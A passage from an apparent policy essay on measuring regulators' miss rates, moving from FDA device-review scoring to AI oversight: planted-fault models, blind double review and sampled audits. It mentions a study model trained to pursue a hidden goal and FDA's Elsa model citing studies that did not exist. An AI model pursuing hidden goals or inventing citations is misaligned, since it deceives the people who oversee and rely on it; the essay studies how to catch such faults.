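This assumes that devices would fail at the same rate without a full review, which can't be tested with the study's data because the FDA had fully reviewed and cleared every device in it. Reviewers may have made companies fix some devices before clearing them, so devices that skipped this review could fail more often. Companies might also prepare their files less carefully if they expected a brief check. Zhalechian and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturers could change what they submit or hide the features that raise their scores, and suggest keeping the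 exact cutoffs secret and updating the program regularly.

The program also learned from recalls, which cover only faults that somebody found. American devices had higher predicted risk, and the researchers suggest this may be partly because the FDA inspects American factories more often. A program trained this way could direct reviewers to places where they already look. The researchers split the devices at random instead of training on older ones and testing on newer ones, so the program might do worse on future products.

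There are only a few dozen frontier models and no long record of recalls, so no one could train such a program to score whole models. Software sorting is better suited to the huge number of records each model produces, as in Anthropic's scan of its old tests. An institute could sort developers' updates and incident reports in the same way, as long as people also read a random sample of what the software set aside.

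In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, a language model that summarizes adverse event reports, compares product labels and helps to choose factories for inspection. The next month, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa sometimes cited studies that did not exist. Checking every citation reduces the time Elsa saves, but reviewers who are too busy to check may rely on an invented study. Faster summaries are therefore not evidence that reviewers miss fewer faults.

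### Measuring misses from the first year

Nobody can say how the 2025 staff cuts changed the FDA's miss rate, because nobody had measured it beforehand. A new AI oversight body could avoid this problem by starting to measure its own miss rate before its staff or budget changes.

An oversight body could begin by testing its staff on models with planted faults. In a 2025 exercise of this kind, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. One model and four teams are too few to estimate how often staff would miss a fault, but the exercise suggests that access can matter as much as skill.

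A government body could commission many models with planted faults and mix them in with its evaluators' normal work. If the evaluators missed 5 of 20 planted faults, the observed miss rate would be 25 percent, but their true miss rate on planted faults could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 49 percent. If they missed 25 of 100, the range would narrow to between 17 and 35 percent. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so the result is more useful for tracking changes over time than for estimating how many real faults evaluators miss.

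In blind double review, two teams examine the same model separately, and the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many real faults both missed. Repeating the review on a randomly chosen fifth of the models would add about 20 percent to the workload. The British and American institutes could do this with little extra work when they both test the same model. They would only need to record their findings separately before comparing them, because a joint list doesn't show which team found what.

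Audits of delegated work should sample individual tests rather than whole reports. If six developers each received two evaluator reports a year, there would be only 12 reports, too few for a 5 percent audit. But if each report covered 50 separate tests, government staff could choose 30 of the 600 at random and repeat them. If evaluators had hidden a problem in 10 percent of the tests, and government staff could find 80 percent of the hidden problems in the tests they repeated, they would have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. Staff should choose the tests only after receiving the reports, so that evaluators cannot take extra care with the ones that will be checked.

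The body should also publish how many technical staff it has, how many left during the year, and how many hours it spent on each model. For each fault that is discovered later, it could publish the date of the first known event, who noticed it, and how long the body took to act. It should record why its tests missed the fault. More staff time might have helped if a test was too short, but not if the developer had withheld the relevant records.

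With these measures in place, the body could run an experiment that no AI regulator has yet allowed. It would randomly assign models to receive either the usual staff hours or twice as many, plant faults in both groups, and compare the miss rates. It would need about 80 planted faults in each group to distinguish reliably between miss rates of 20 and 40 percent. In the simple model, cutting staff by one-fifth raises the miss rate from 20 to 28 percent, and detecting that smaller difference as reliably would require about 440 faults in each group.
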